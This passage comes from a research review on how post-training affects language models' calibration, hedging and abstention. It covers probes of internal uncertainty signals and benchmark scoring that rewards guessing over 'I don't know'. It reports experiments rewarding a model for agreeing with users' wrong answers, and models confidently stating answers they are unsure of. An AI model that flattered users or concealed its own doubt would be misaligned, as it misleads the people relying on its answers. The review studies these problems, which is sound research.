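| SFT | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

SFT gave by far the most reliable confidence. The paper's abstract says that GRPO and DPO made confidence less reliable, but the averages only partly support this. Calibration error (ECE) fell with both methods, which is an improvement, while AUROC stayed about the same with GRPO and fell slightly with DPO.

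Xie and colleagues attribute the lower ECE to higher accuracy. That can't be the main reason on TriviaQA without retrieved documents, where GRPO lowered ECE from 0.255 to 0.191 while accuracy rose by only 0.2 points. The researchers sorted these answers by confidence into ten groups of equal size, and the table shows the middle groups.

| Group, from least confident | SFT: accuracy | SFT: confidence | GRPO: accuracy | GRPO: confidence |
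|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4th | 23% | 31% | 30% | 0% |
| 5th | 44% | 46% | 44% | 1% |
| 6th | 64% | 64% | 67% | 96% |
| 7th | 81% | 78% | 79% | 100% |

The GRPO model's confidence jumps from near zero to near certainty at around 50% accuracy. Its reward encouraged this, because the training data included the question "Is this answer correct?" and GRPO rewarded a correct "Yes" or "No". If an answer has a 44% chance of being right, the model earns the most reward by always replying "No". SFT's cross-entropy loss is instead lowest when the model gives "Yes" a probability of 44%. The starting model's confidence jumped at a lower accuracy, so the model was nearly certain of answers that were right only a third of the time. GRPO moved the jump to a better point but didn't make it more gradual.

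One limit on what the experiment can show about the training stages is that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had already been through RL. On a set of yes-or-no questions, nine of the ten confidence groups already averaged 100% confidence, so more RL had little room to make the model more confident. The SFT result shows that SFT can repair confidence after RL, but not how much damage the first round of RL had done.

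Second, the rejected replies in the DPO pairs were artificial. For maths and trivia they were empty strings, so these pairs taught the model to prefer an answer over an empty reply, rather than a right answer over a wrong one or a plain statement over a hedge. For the other tasks they were randomly chosen wrong labels. Developers' preference pairs usually contain two real replies, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary preference optimization.

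Third, SFT trained the model on the same kind of self-assessment that the researchers later tested, using both right and wrong answers. Ordinary instruction data may contain nothing similar, and in the maths experiment by Li and colleagues, SFT without such data slightly worsened confidence before reasoning.

The method was still useful as a repair. For maths and trivia, Xie and colleagues used the model's own correct replies as examples, because the standard maths solutions had lowered maths accuracy from 92.5% to 83.1%. They then had the model look up documents for a trivia question only when its confidence was below a threshold. As they raised the threshold from 10% to 90%, the starting model's lookup rate rose only from 25% to 31%, but the SFT model's rose from 2% to 84%. The SFT model looked up documents for 58% of the questions and got 95% of the accuracy gain it would have got from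 looking them up for every question.

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports a clearer increase in confidence from RL. In its experiment, GRPO raised the average confidence of Qwen3-8B from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and a measure of overconfidence from 0.312 to 0.362.

### Overconfidence from a detail of the algorithm

The choice of RL algorithm can produce overconfidence even when the reward favours accurate probabilities. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) compared four algorithms by training Qwen3-4B to predict whether disabling a gene would have a strong effect on a cell. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, which is highest on average when the model states the true probability.

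| Algorithm | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.292 | 0.69 | 67% |
| GRPO without division by the standard deviation | 0.036 | 0.72 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.040 | 0.72 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.038 | 0.72 | 67% |

Standard GRPO divides each reply's advantage over the group average by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose an outcome has a true probability of 80%, and the model predicts 80% in one reply and 95% in another. The 95% prediction earns 0.17 more than the 80% prediction if the outcome occurs and 1.39 less if it doesn't. On average it earns 0.14 less, so training should favour 80%.

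With only two replies in the group, dividing by the standard deviation makes both differences the same size. The 95% prediction gets +1 when the outcome occurs and −1 when it doesn't, which averages +0.6. The rare, large penalty for overconfidence is now the same size as the frequent, small gain, so training favours the exaggerated prediction.

This task differs from ordinary question answering because the outcomes are uncertain and the model states a probability each time. But the experiment shows that a result for GRPO may not hold for other RL algorithms, or even for GRPO without this division step. Shi and colleagues used PPO, so the division can't explain the loss of refusals they observed.

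### Rewarding agreement with wrong answers

*Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) tested whether rewarding flattery also harms calibration. Each training prompt gave Qwen3-8B a trivia question and a wrong answer that the user claimed to believe. Under GRPO, agreeing with the user earned 1, contradicting the user earned −1, and other replies earned 0.2. Words such as "certainly" and "definitely" could earn up to 0.5 more. For comparison, Sahoo trained a second copy of the model with SFT on correct answers and left a third without fine-tuning.

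| Version | ECE on 1,000 MMLU questions | 95% interval | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 0.097 | 0.075–0.126 | 55.6% |
| SFT on correct answers | 0.099 | 0.081–0.130 | 53.9% |
| GRPO rewarding agreement | 0.103 | 0.082–0.135 | 54.9% |

The result is essentially null, despite the title. The model trained to agree had an ECE 0.006 higher than the untouched model (p = 0.38) and 0.005 higher than the SFT model (p = 0.41), and differences this small would often arise by chance. After Sahoo applied a correction to the probabilities, the model trained to agree still had a higher ECE than the SFT model (0.042 against 0.037). But the untouched model had the highest ECE, at 0.060, so this doesn't point to lasting damage from the reward.

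The reward may have had little effect on the model. Before training, Qwen3-8B already corrected the user in two of three sampled conversations. GRPO compared only four replies at a time, and if all four contradicted the user, there was no agreement to reinforce. The MMLU questions also didn't include an answer suggested by a user, so they couldn't be used to detect overconfidence that appears only when a user proposes something false. Sahoo estimates that reliably detecting a difference of 0.006 would take 5,000 to 10,000 test questions, a stronger training signal, or both.

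## Whether internal signs of uncertainty survive post-training

The word "suppression" fits only if post-trained models still contain information about their likely errors that they leave out of their replies. Researchers look for this information in a model's activations, the numbers each layer computes as it processes text. Post-trained models do contain signals of unfamiliarity and low confidence, but these signals miss many errors, and nobody has measured any of them at every stage of training.

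### Known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for signs that a model recognizes a name. They used sparse autoencoders, which approximate a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, where a direction often corresponds to one concept. Other researchers had trained these autoencoders on the base versions of Gemma 2, using pretraining text.

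The researchers asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong. They then searched for directions that were active almost only on known names, or almost only on unknown ones, in all four categories. The best ones were in the middle layers. One was active on "LeBron James" and "12 Angry Men", and another on the invented "Wilson Brown" and "20 Angry Men".

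Next, they tested these directions in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, whose training had included examples of declining to answer. When they added the "unknown" direction to its activations, the model declined almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities. When they altered the weights so that no layer could write to that direction, it declined far fewer than the unmodified model. Adding the "known" direction slightly reduced refusals.

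A direction found in the base model therefore helps control refusals in the chat model. Most likely, pretraining produced the familiarity signal and fine-tuning connected it to a new kind of reply. The removal experiment is better evidence for this than the addition experiment, because the added direction was about twice as large as the model's normal activations. Adding it also reduced later layers' attention to the name, which would make the fact harder to retrieve. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

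Ferrando and colleagues also studied questions that chat models had answered instead of declining. In an earlier Gemma 2B chat model, the activity of one direction just before the answer separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73. On ordinary web text, the same direction was most active on passages about undisclosed information, such as a fire whose cause was still under investigation. This is close to a direct observation of suppression, because the model answered despite an internal sign that it was likely to be wrong.

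### A default refusal that familiar names switch off

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, described in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They built a more interpretable approximation of the model, traced how its features affected one another, and tested the hypotheses this produced by changing activations in the real model.

The model replied that it could find no record of such a sports figure when asked in a chat which sport Michael Batkin plays. Features that promote "can't answer" replies appear to be active by default in chats. Features for known people and known answers inhibit these default features, so the model answered "Basketball" when asked about Michael Jordan. Strengthening the "known answer" features in the Batkin question made the model name a seemingly random sport. Weakening them in the Jordan question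 sometimes made it produce words such as "Hypothetical".

The mechanism can fail when the name is familiar but the answer is not. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave the title of a famous paper he did not write. Several "known" features were weakly active, and strongly inhibiting them eventually led to a refusal. The model declined when the question was about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of the study's authors. The Karpathy error doesn't fit the idea of suppressed doubt very well, because recognition of the name had turned off the signal that would have led the model to decline.

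In this case, fine-tuning seems to have made the model express more uncertainty. Without the chat format, the model completed a sentence about Batkin's sport with "Pickleball". But that completion came from the fine-tuned model rather than a base checkpoint, so the comparison shows the effect of the chat format and only suggests what fine-tuning added. The experiments on Gemma 2 are better evidence that fine-tuning reuses a signal from pretraining.

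The explanation is also incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues had to change the features by much more than their normal activity, and activating the "unknown name" features did not make the model decline the Jordan question. Their method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### A truth signal before and after fine-tuning

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares base and post-trained models more directly. The researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B true and false statements, such as "The city of Seattle is in France", and subtracted the average activations for false statements from those for true ones. They used the resulting direction, which represents truth, as a probe, a simple classifier that reads information from activations.

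They also tested two models trained from this base, the SFT version of Tulu 3 and Meta's Instruct version. On six sets of statements, the base model's probe was usually slightly more accurate on the later models than their own probes, and it was never more than 2.3 percentage points less accurate. Adding the base model's direction changed the later models' "TRUE" and "FALSE" replies about as effectively as adding their own.

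By contrast, the direction that controls refusals of harmful requests did change. Adding the Instruct model's own refusal direction made it refuse every harmless request in a sample, while adding the base model's direction made it refuse only 8%. Post-training can therefore change how a model refuses while leaving its representation of truth mostly intact.

Du and colleagues also compared "entropy neurons", which sharpen or flatten the output distribution much as a temperature setting does. These neurons were largely the same before and after post-training, so they do not explain why confidence rose. The truth experiment tested statements that the researchers supplied, so it does not show whether a model retains information about its own likely errors. The two later models came from separate training recipes, so they are not successive stages of one training process.

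### Changing confidence inside a model

Kumaran and colleagues found that confidence recorded in one phase predicted abstention in the next, then tested whether changing an internal confidence signal would change how often a model abstains. They took 50 questions that Gemma 3 27B had answered correctly, half with high confidence and half with low, and computed the difference between the two groups' average activations. They then added or subtracted this difference while the model answered 500 other questions, each with an option to abstain.

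Without intervention, the model abstained on about 28% of the questions. The strongest push towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest push towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. In a statistical analysis, a shift in confidence between answering and abstaining accounted for 67% of the effect, and a change in the rule that turns confidence into a decision accounted for 26%.

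That 67% is weaker evidence than it appears. The measure of confidence included the probability of the abstention option, and the model chose the most probable option, so the measure nearly restated the outcome. The intervention was also not very selective. The model's accuracy on the questions it answered was 59.2% when it was pushed to be most cautious and 53.7% when it was pushed to be most confident. If the added direction had closely tracked the chance of error, abstaining on so many more questions should have raised accuracy more.

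The table gives the study's figures for stated confidence and token probabilities. The arrows show ECE before and after a correction fitted on other questions.

| Model | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, token probabilities | AUROC, stated | AUROC, token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.241 → 0.018 | 0.388 → 0.033 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o | 0.266 → 0.001 | 0.257 → 0.037 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 0.159 → 0.032 | 0.242 → 0.107 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
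| Qwen 80B | 0.187 → 0.005 | 0.290 → 0.079 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

The paper mainly compares uncorrected stated confidence (ECE of 0.16 to 0.27) with corrected token probabilities (ECE of 0.03 to 0.11). Most of that gap comes from correcting only one of the two. Before correction, the token probabilities were worse calibrated than the stated confidence in three of the four models. The difference in AUROC is more important because no rescaling removes it. Token probabilities contained information about errors that the models did not use when stating their confidence.

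The confidence threshold for answering also differed between models. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain at a corrected confidence of about 77%, and Gemma at about 38%. Post-training might therefore change how often a model abstains by moving this threshold, without changing the confidence signal. Kumaran and colleagues leave open whether RLHF or something else sets the threshold, and they tested no base models.

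### Hidden information about errors

Several studies have found that probes are a better guide to whether a model's answers are right than what the model says about them. *No Answer Needed* describes a probe that predicts from the question alone whether the model will answer correctly. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) notes that such probes beat chance on trivia but do worse on mathematics. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a probe on a forecasting model had an expected calibration error of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the model's stated probabilities. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) gives the example of a reasoning model that stated a confidence of 90 for a wrong answer, although a probe on its activations was well calibrated on average.

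One possible reason is that stated confidence draws on different information. *Not One Belief* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) found that the direction a probe uses to predict accuracy is almost at right angles to the direction behind stated confidence, so a change along one would have little effect on the other.

A probe may add little to what the token probabilities contain. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked Qwen3-0.6B whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did not, but the model answered "YES" every time. A probe separated valid conclusions from invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.96, while the difference between the model's own scores for "YES" and "NO" reached 0.89. The model always favoured "YES", but by less when the conclusion was invalid. Moving the cut-off between the two answers raised accuracy from 50% to 81%.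 In the 8-billion-parameter version, the probe's AUROC was only 0.008 higher than that of the model's own scores.

The base version of the 0.6B model already leaned heavily towards "YES", so Villuri and colleagues conclude that preference training did not cause this bias. The base 4B model did not have it. Here a model's answers leave out a judgement that its output scores contain, but the omission began in pretraining. The finding concerns logical validity in small models, so it may not apply to hedging about facts.

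They also probed longer written answers. Ten visible features of the text, including its length and completeness, predicted correctness at least as well as the activations did. In the 4B model, the AUROC was 0.95 for the visible features and 0.82 for the activations. Some probes that seem to detect hidden doubt may therefore be detecting badly formed answers.

### Errors that resemble knowledge

The Karpathy mistake belongs to a wider class of errors. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something about the subject, whether or not the result is true. For example, a model may use Barack Obama's strong association with Chicago to say correctly that he studied there, or wrongly that he was born there.

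To separate such errors from blind guesses, the researchers blocked information from passing from the subject's name to the end of the prompt. They classed an error as associated with the subject if this changed the model's predictions more than it did, on average, for correct answers. Llama 3 8B made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 other errors on 12,293 questions.

Existing detection methods identified unassociated errors well, with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.93, but reached only 0.48 to 0.69 on associated ones. Similarly, a model trained to decline questions did so for 82% of those that had produced unassociated errors, but only 33% of those that had produced associated ones. If a model can't distinguish an error from knowledge, it isn't suppressing uncertainty when it states that error without hedging.

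Associated errors made up only 16% of all errors, but about 29% of errors on the subjects with the most Wikipedia views. For those subjects, 14% of answers were associated errors and 34% were other errors. Many real questions are about well-known subjects, so tests on obscure names may overestimate how often a model has a usable warning. Huang and colleagues could still detect some confident errors with a classifier trained on late-layer activations.

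### Probes that fail on new questions

Probes trained to detect errors on one set of questions often fail on another, which suggests that models don't have one general signal of likely error. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) found that both simple probes and more elaborate detectors were close to random outside their training data, even on similar question-answering tasks. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) reports that detectors trained on one domain also fail on others.

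*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) compared the directions that probes learned on different tasks. Most pairs had a cosine similarity below 0.5, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Probes transferred only between tasks with similar directions. The title overstates this result, since a similarity of 0.4, for example, is far from a right angle. The truth probes of Du and colleagues did transfer between topics, but that study used short, simple statements.

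Probes can also transfer between models. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025), a probe trained on one model's text usually detected invented names in another model's text almost as well, with an AUC within 0.02 to 0.04. This is useful for monitoring. But a probe that works on another model's text is responding to the claim in the text, so its success doesn't prove that the model that wrote the claim had any internal sign of doubt at the time.

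### The missing comparison across stages

None of these experiments measures the same uncertainty signal after each stage of pretraining, SFT, preference optimization and RLVR. Ferrando and colleagues used a direction from a base model to change a finished chat model's behavior, Du and colleagues compared separate branches, and Kumaran and colleagues tested only instruction-tuned models. The intervention experiments also measured only refusals or abstentions, so we don't know whether these signals affect milder hedges such as "I think it's".

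The checkpoints needed to test whether internal signs of uncertainty survive post-training are public. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tested how well OLMo 2 7B tracked information from its prompt after each of the four training stages. At supervised fine-tuning (SFT), probe accuracy rose from 79% to 95%, and the model's failures to recall the information fell from 194 to 58 out of 400. Both changed little in later stages.

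A similar study of uncertainty would train a probe to predict wrong answers at each checkpoint, test the base model's probe on later checkpoints, and count hedges and abstentions on the same questions. If the base model's probe stayed accurate after a training stage but the model hedged less on the answers the probe flagged, that stage would have taught the model to suppress uncertainty. If even a newly trained probe was less accurate, the stage would probably have damaged the signal itself.

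## How benchmarks score abstention and whether that shapes training

Some post-trained models contain information about their own errors that doesn't appear in their replies, so developers could in principle train them to admit doubt more often. That training can lower a model's benchmark scores, because most popular benchmarks count "I don't know" as a wrong answer. Developers therefore have a reason to prefer models that guess, but there is much less evidence that this incentive has changed the models they release.

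### Nine of ten popular benchmarks give no credit for abstaining

Kalai and colleagues surveyed ten benchmarks that counted towards four well-known leaderboards in June 2025. Nine of them grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". These include GPQA and MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice tests of academic knowledge), SWE-bench (fixing reported software bugs), and Humanity's Last Exam (2,500 expert-level questions).

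The exception is WildBench, in which a language model rates replies to real user requests from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem gets a 3 or 4, and a fair reply with flaws such as factual errors gets a 5 or 6. An honest "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a reply containing invented facts.

Humanity's Last Exam also reports each model's calibration error, but separately from the headline accuracy. Kalai and colleagues point out that this figure can't replace a count of false statements. A model that answered every question wrongly, but stated 0% confidence each time, would have no calibration error.

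The survey is small, and the researchers chose the leaderboards themselves. HELM, the project behind one of them, also includes tests in which "I don't know" is often the right answer, but those tests don't count towards the leaderboard in the survey. Another of the four, the Open LLM Leaderboard, stopped updating in 2025. Still, developers report results on these benchmarks. Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, included results on GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam.

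The incentive to guess is stronger on multiple-choice benchmarks than on open questions. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) notes that on multiple-choice tests, guessing scores better than abstaining even if the model knows nothing about the subject. With four options, random guessing earns 25 points per hundred questions on average. On open questions, a model gains from guessing only if it has some idea of the answer, and the gain may be very small.

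### A small penalty reverses the ranking of two OpenAI models

In a post on OpenAI's website, Kalai and colleagues illustrate the problem with two models' results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last two columns give points per hundred questions, first with no penalty for errors and then with one point deducted per error.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | No penalty | Penalty of 1 |
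|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24 | 24 − 75 = −51 |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 22 | 22 − 26 = −4 |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini scores slightly higher. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, GPT-5-thinking-mini scores far higher, although both models would have done better by abstaining on every question. With a penalty of L, the two models tie when 24 − 75L = 22 − 26L, which gives L = 2/49, or about 0.04. This corresponds to a confidence threshold of about 4%, so the accuracy ranking suits only a user who wants an answer even when it has less than a 4% chance of being right.

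Kalai and colleagues later repeated the test on GPT-5-mini and o4-mini. GPT-5-mini abstained on 63.2% of the questions and got 16.0% right, while o4-mini got 20.6% right. They then told both models that only right answers would earn credit and that they should make their best guess. GPT-5-mini's abstentions fell to 1.5% and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, just above o4-mini's 20.2%.

The extra guesses show that GPT-5-mini had chosen well when to abstain. They added 5.8 percentage points of right answers and 55.9 of wrong ones. If the model's other answers were as accurate as before, only about 9% of the extra guesses were right, compared with 43% of the answers it had given without being told to guess. The result also means a cautious model doesn't have to lose on an accuracy benchmark, because the developer can add an instruction to guess.

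### Four leading models under a stated penalty

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested open rubrics, which state the scoring rule in the question, on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. (The notes published with their code, *Reproducing the experiments*, list GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-5.)

The experiment tested which scoring rules would encourage a developer to adopt a simple method for reducing errors. The method asks the model the same question twice and has it judge whether its two answers are consistent. If they are, the model gives the first answer. Otherwise, it replies "I don't know". The table shows results without and with this check. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published scores.

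| Model | Right | Wrong | Score, penalty of 1 | Rule stated, no penalty | Rule stated, penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

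The check removed about a third of Claude Opus 4.5's errors and about two-thirds of the other models' errors. But it lowered accuracy by 3 to 13 percentage points, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the question stated the rule, the check improved every score.

The researchers used a different method for the column with a stated rule and no penalty. Abstaining is pointless under that rule, so they had the model choose the better of its two answers. The check also raised all four scores at a penalty of 1 when the rule was not stated, so a penalty alone is enough to reward caution. Stating the rule helps because one system can then do well under every penalty.

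Telling Claude Opus 4.5 to guess raised its accuracy from 37% to 46%, so its score without that instruction partly reflected how often it abstained.

Without the check, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, even though the questions stated the rule. This means that fewer than 75% of the answers they gave were right at a penalty of 3, and fewer than 90% at a penalty of 9. The models generally abstained more at higher penalties, but not enough to avoid negative scores.

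The test shows which scores would make an error-reducing method look good or bad, and so demonstrates an incentive. It doesn't show how developers respond to that incentive, and the researchers trained no models.

### Naming abstention matters more than the threshold

Moon also tested whether the 12 checkpoints from the stage comparisons follow a stated threshold. At a 75% threshold, they abstained on 20% of questions on average, but adding the line that offered "I abstain" as a reply raised this to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. A model that followed the threshold should have abstained at least as often at 90% as at 50%.

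Abstention was already above 90%, so it had little room to rise. But it didn't rise without the added line either, falling by 5.5 points over the same range. Four other models had more room, abstaining on 38% to 66% of questions even with the line, and the higher threshold raised their abstention by at most 3.4 points.

Much of the effect came from how the prompt offered abstention. The line about "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 4% to 54% even when the prompt stated no scoring rule. At the 75% threshold, a sentence permitting abstention without mentioning a number led to a rate of 55%, while a request for brevity led to 9%.

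Some decisions were also inconsistent. If a model declines a question when it needs to be 50% sure, it should also decline when it needs to be 90% sure. Across five thresholds without the added line, models broke this rule on an average of 13.5% of questions, and one checkpoint broke it on 40%. Moon notes that these may not be mistakes, because the stated threshold might itself change a model's belief about its answer.

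The models may not have known how likely they were to be right, so Moon told each one the probability that its own answer was correct and asked whether to give the answer. On a scale where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it, the models averaged 0.04. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored higher, at 0.46 and 0.31. Yet with the "I abstain" line, the higher threshold raised their abstention on ordinary questions by only 3.4 and 2.6 points.

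### Why more abstention is not proof of better judgement

A model can abstain more often just because a prompt makes "I abstain" an obvious reply. A model with good judgement declines the questions it would probably get wrong and still answers the rest. GPT-5-mini showed some of this judgement, since few of the guesses it withheld were right.

Moon's models were much worse at choosing which questions to decline. With the "I abstain" line and a threshold of 50%, the final Olmo 3 checkpoint declined 483 of 500 questions. When it had to answer those 483, it got 32% right. Declining all of them would have been correct if each answer had the same 32% chance of being right, but some were much more likely to be right than others, and the model lost the benefit of answering those questions.

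At the 50% threshold, an external rule scored higher than the "I abstain" line. Moon had each model assess its own answer, converted the assessment into a probability and gave the answer only if the probability exceeded the threshold. With this rule, the models answered 46% of the questions with 71% accuracy, on average over the 12 checkpoints. With the "I abstain" line, they answered only 7%, with 82% accuracy. When each error lost one point, the models scored about 0.18 points per question with the rule and about 0.05 with the line.

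But the rule needed labelled questions similar to those in the test. When Moon set the rule using TriviaQA and applied it to the more obscure questions in PopQA, it scored worse at 75% than abstaining on every question.

### Training a model to follow the threshold

Moon then trained Olmo 3 7B Instruct on 2,276 trivia questions to decide for itself whether to answer or abstain. When a prompt stated a threshold of 50% or 90%, the target reply was an answer if the model's estimated chance of being right exceeded that threshold, and an abstention otherwise. The target was always an answer in prompts that stated no rule or told the model never to abstain.

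The trained model did not apply the rule consistently to other thresholds. It answered 31% of test questions at a threshold of 50%, but only 17% at 30%, where it should have answered more. It answered 4% at 60%, 1% at 75% and none at 90%. One reason may be that the training target at 90% was an answer for only 3.3% of questions, so the model mostly learned to abstain whenever it saw that number.

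The new caution also depended on the wording of the prompt. When Moon added a request for a reply of only a few words, the share of questions the model answered at 75% rose from 1% to more than 93%.

A second version, trained at four thresholds, answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, from 64% at a threshold of 30% to 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%. It scored better than abstaining on every question would have at thresholds of 40% and 60%, which had not appeared in its training, but not at 75%. It still failed a test of whether its decisions matched the rule used to train it, and the request for brevity again made it answer 93% of the questions.

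Training worked better on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. At the 75% threshold, which was absent from its training, its score rose from −0.05 points per question before training to 0.09 after. This was a single training run with 500 test questions, but it suggests that Olmo 3's failure is not universal.

### How often deployed models abstain

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from the testing company Artificial Analysis, is one of the best-known tests that penalize errors. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and abstentions count as zero. Guessing therefore raises a model's expected score only when the guess is more than 50% likely to be right.

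When the test appeared in November 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero, and Gemini 3 Pro led with 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. DeepLearning.AI's *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* put its accuracy at 54% and its hallucination rate at 88%. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among replies that were not correct, not among all replies. TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* reported a rate of 91% for another Google model.

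The best models had improved considerably by autumn 2026. The table combines the early result with two from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Some shares are calculated from the published scores and are approximate.

| Model | Net score | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, original test | 13 | 54% | 41% | 5% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, v1.1 | 54 | 59% | 5% | 37% |
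| Claude Fable 5.1, v1.1 | 46 | 68% | 22% | 10% |

Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, but Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score because it made far fewer errors. As with the two OpenAI models, the better choice depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do.

Version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so net scores can't be compared across the two versions. The hallucination rate should be less affected because it excludes correct answers. That rate was 88% for Gemini 3 Pro and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon.

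A model can have a low hallucination rate and still fail to answer many questions correctly. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4%, but its net score was not among the top three, so it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly and abstained or given a partial answer on at least about half. In an earlier snapshot, Artificial Analysis listed the lowest rate as 1%, for the small model MiniCPM5-1B. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero.

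Other tests also found high abstention rates. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), GPT-oss-20B declined 56% of the questions, GPT-5-mini 50% and Claude Sonnet 4 49%. The same benchmark shows that models with equal accuracy can hallucinate at very different rates. Its first check of each reply counted 38.8% of replies as accurate for both Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, but 30% as hallucinated for Llama and 59% for Gemma. Llama abstained more often, which accounts for most of the difference.

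Developers report mixed results. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions, giving more right answers and more wrong ones, for a slightly lower net score. In its assessment of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic describes a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure about. But it found that Claude Sonnet 5 hallucinated markedly less than Sonnet 4.6. Some developers disclose less, and Mashable has questioned Google about the lack of hallucination data in Gemini's system cards.

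### Whether benchmark scores have changed models

Benchmarks can explain overconfident models only if developers choose models by scores that favour guessing and those choices reduce abstention. Scoring that favours guessing is well documented, and the reports on Olmo 3 and K2-Horizon show that some developers use benchmark scores to choose checkpoints and training data. But neither report shows that these choices made a model abstain less.

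Kalai and colleagues say that developers in effect optimize scores throughout development, including when they choose data, architectures and algorithms. Three of the four researchers work or have worked at OpenAI, so they may have seen this happen, but the paper presents no internal records or experiments to support it. The post on OpenAI's website says, more cautiously, that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations" but motivate developers to build models that guess.

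Choosing checkpoints by accuracy could plausibly favor models that abstain less. Suppose two checkpoints have the same knowledge, but one abstains on a tenth of the questions while the other guesses and gets a fifth of those right. The one that abstains scores two percentage points lower, which could be enough for a developer to choose the other. But if all the checkpoints that training produces abstain about equally often, choosing the most accurate one will hardly change how often the final model abstains.

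The evidence that scoring affects abstention is much stronger when a right-or-wrong score is also the training reward, a distinction that *The Missing "I Don't Know"* draws. The experiment by Wei and colleagues showed that changing only the score for abstentions can determine whether a model abstains at all. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) reports that a reward for factual accuracy led a Qwen3 model to abstain on 55% of PopQA questions. But these experiments don't show that leaderboards led developers to choose right-or-wrong rewards. Developers may have chosen them because they are the easiest to compute.

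There is also evidence that accuracy scores don't always decide what developers release. OpenAI released GPT-5-thinking-mini even though it was slightly less accurate on SimpleQA than o4-mini, and it published both models' results. The newer model abstained much more often, so its release shows that a developer can accept lower accuracy in exchange for fewer errors.

Google's hallucination rates fell after AA-Omniscience appeared, which is the most suggestive sign that a benchmark can influence developers. Artificial Analysis had also added the test to its Intelligence Index, a widely used overall ranking, which gave developers more reason to care about it. However, Google may have reduced false answers to help its users, and the two generations of Gemini differ in many other ways. Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than its predecessor, even while such tests were becoming more prominent.

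If these benchmarks influence training, they would also affect mainly abstention, because developers have no direct reason to remove a hedge when the grader checks only the final answer.

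## Trials of corrective data and training objectives

If changing one stage of training restores hedges and abstentions, that stage can control expressed uncertainty, but it may not have caused their loss. This report has already described some repairs: corrected reward models, unanswerable problems in RL, SFT after RL, a ceiling on DPO's margin and training on stated thresholds. The trials below change the examples or the objective at stages from pretraining to RL. Most of these changes reduce errors, but many also lead the model to give fewer correct answers.

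### Labelling the questions a model can't answer

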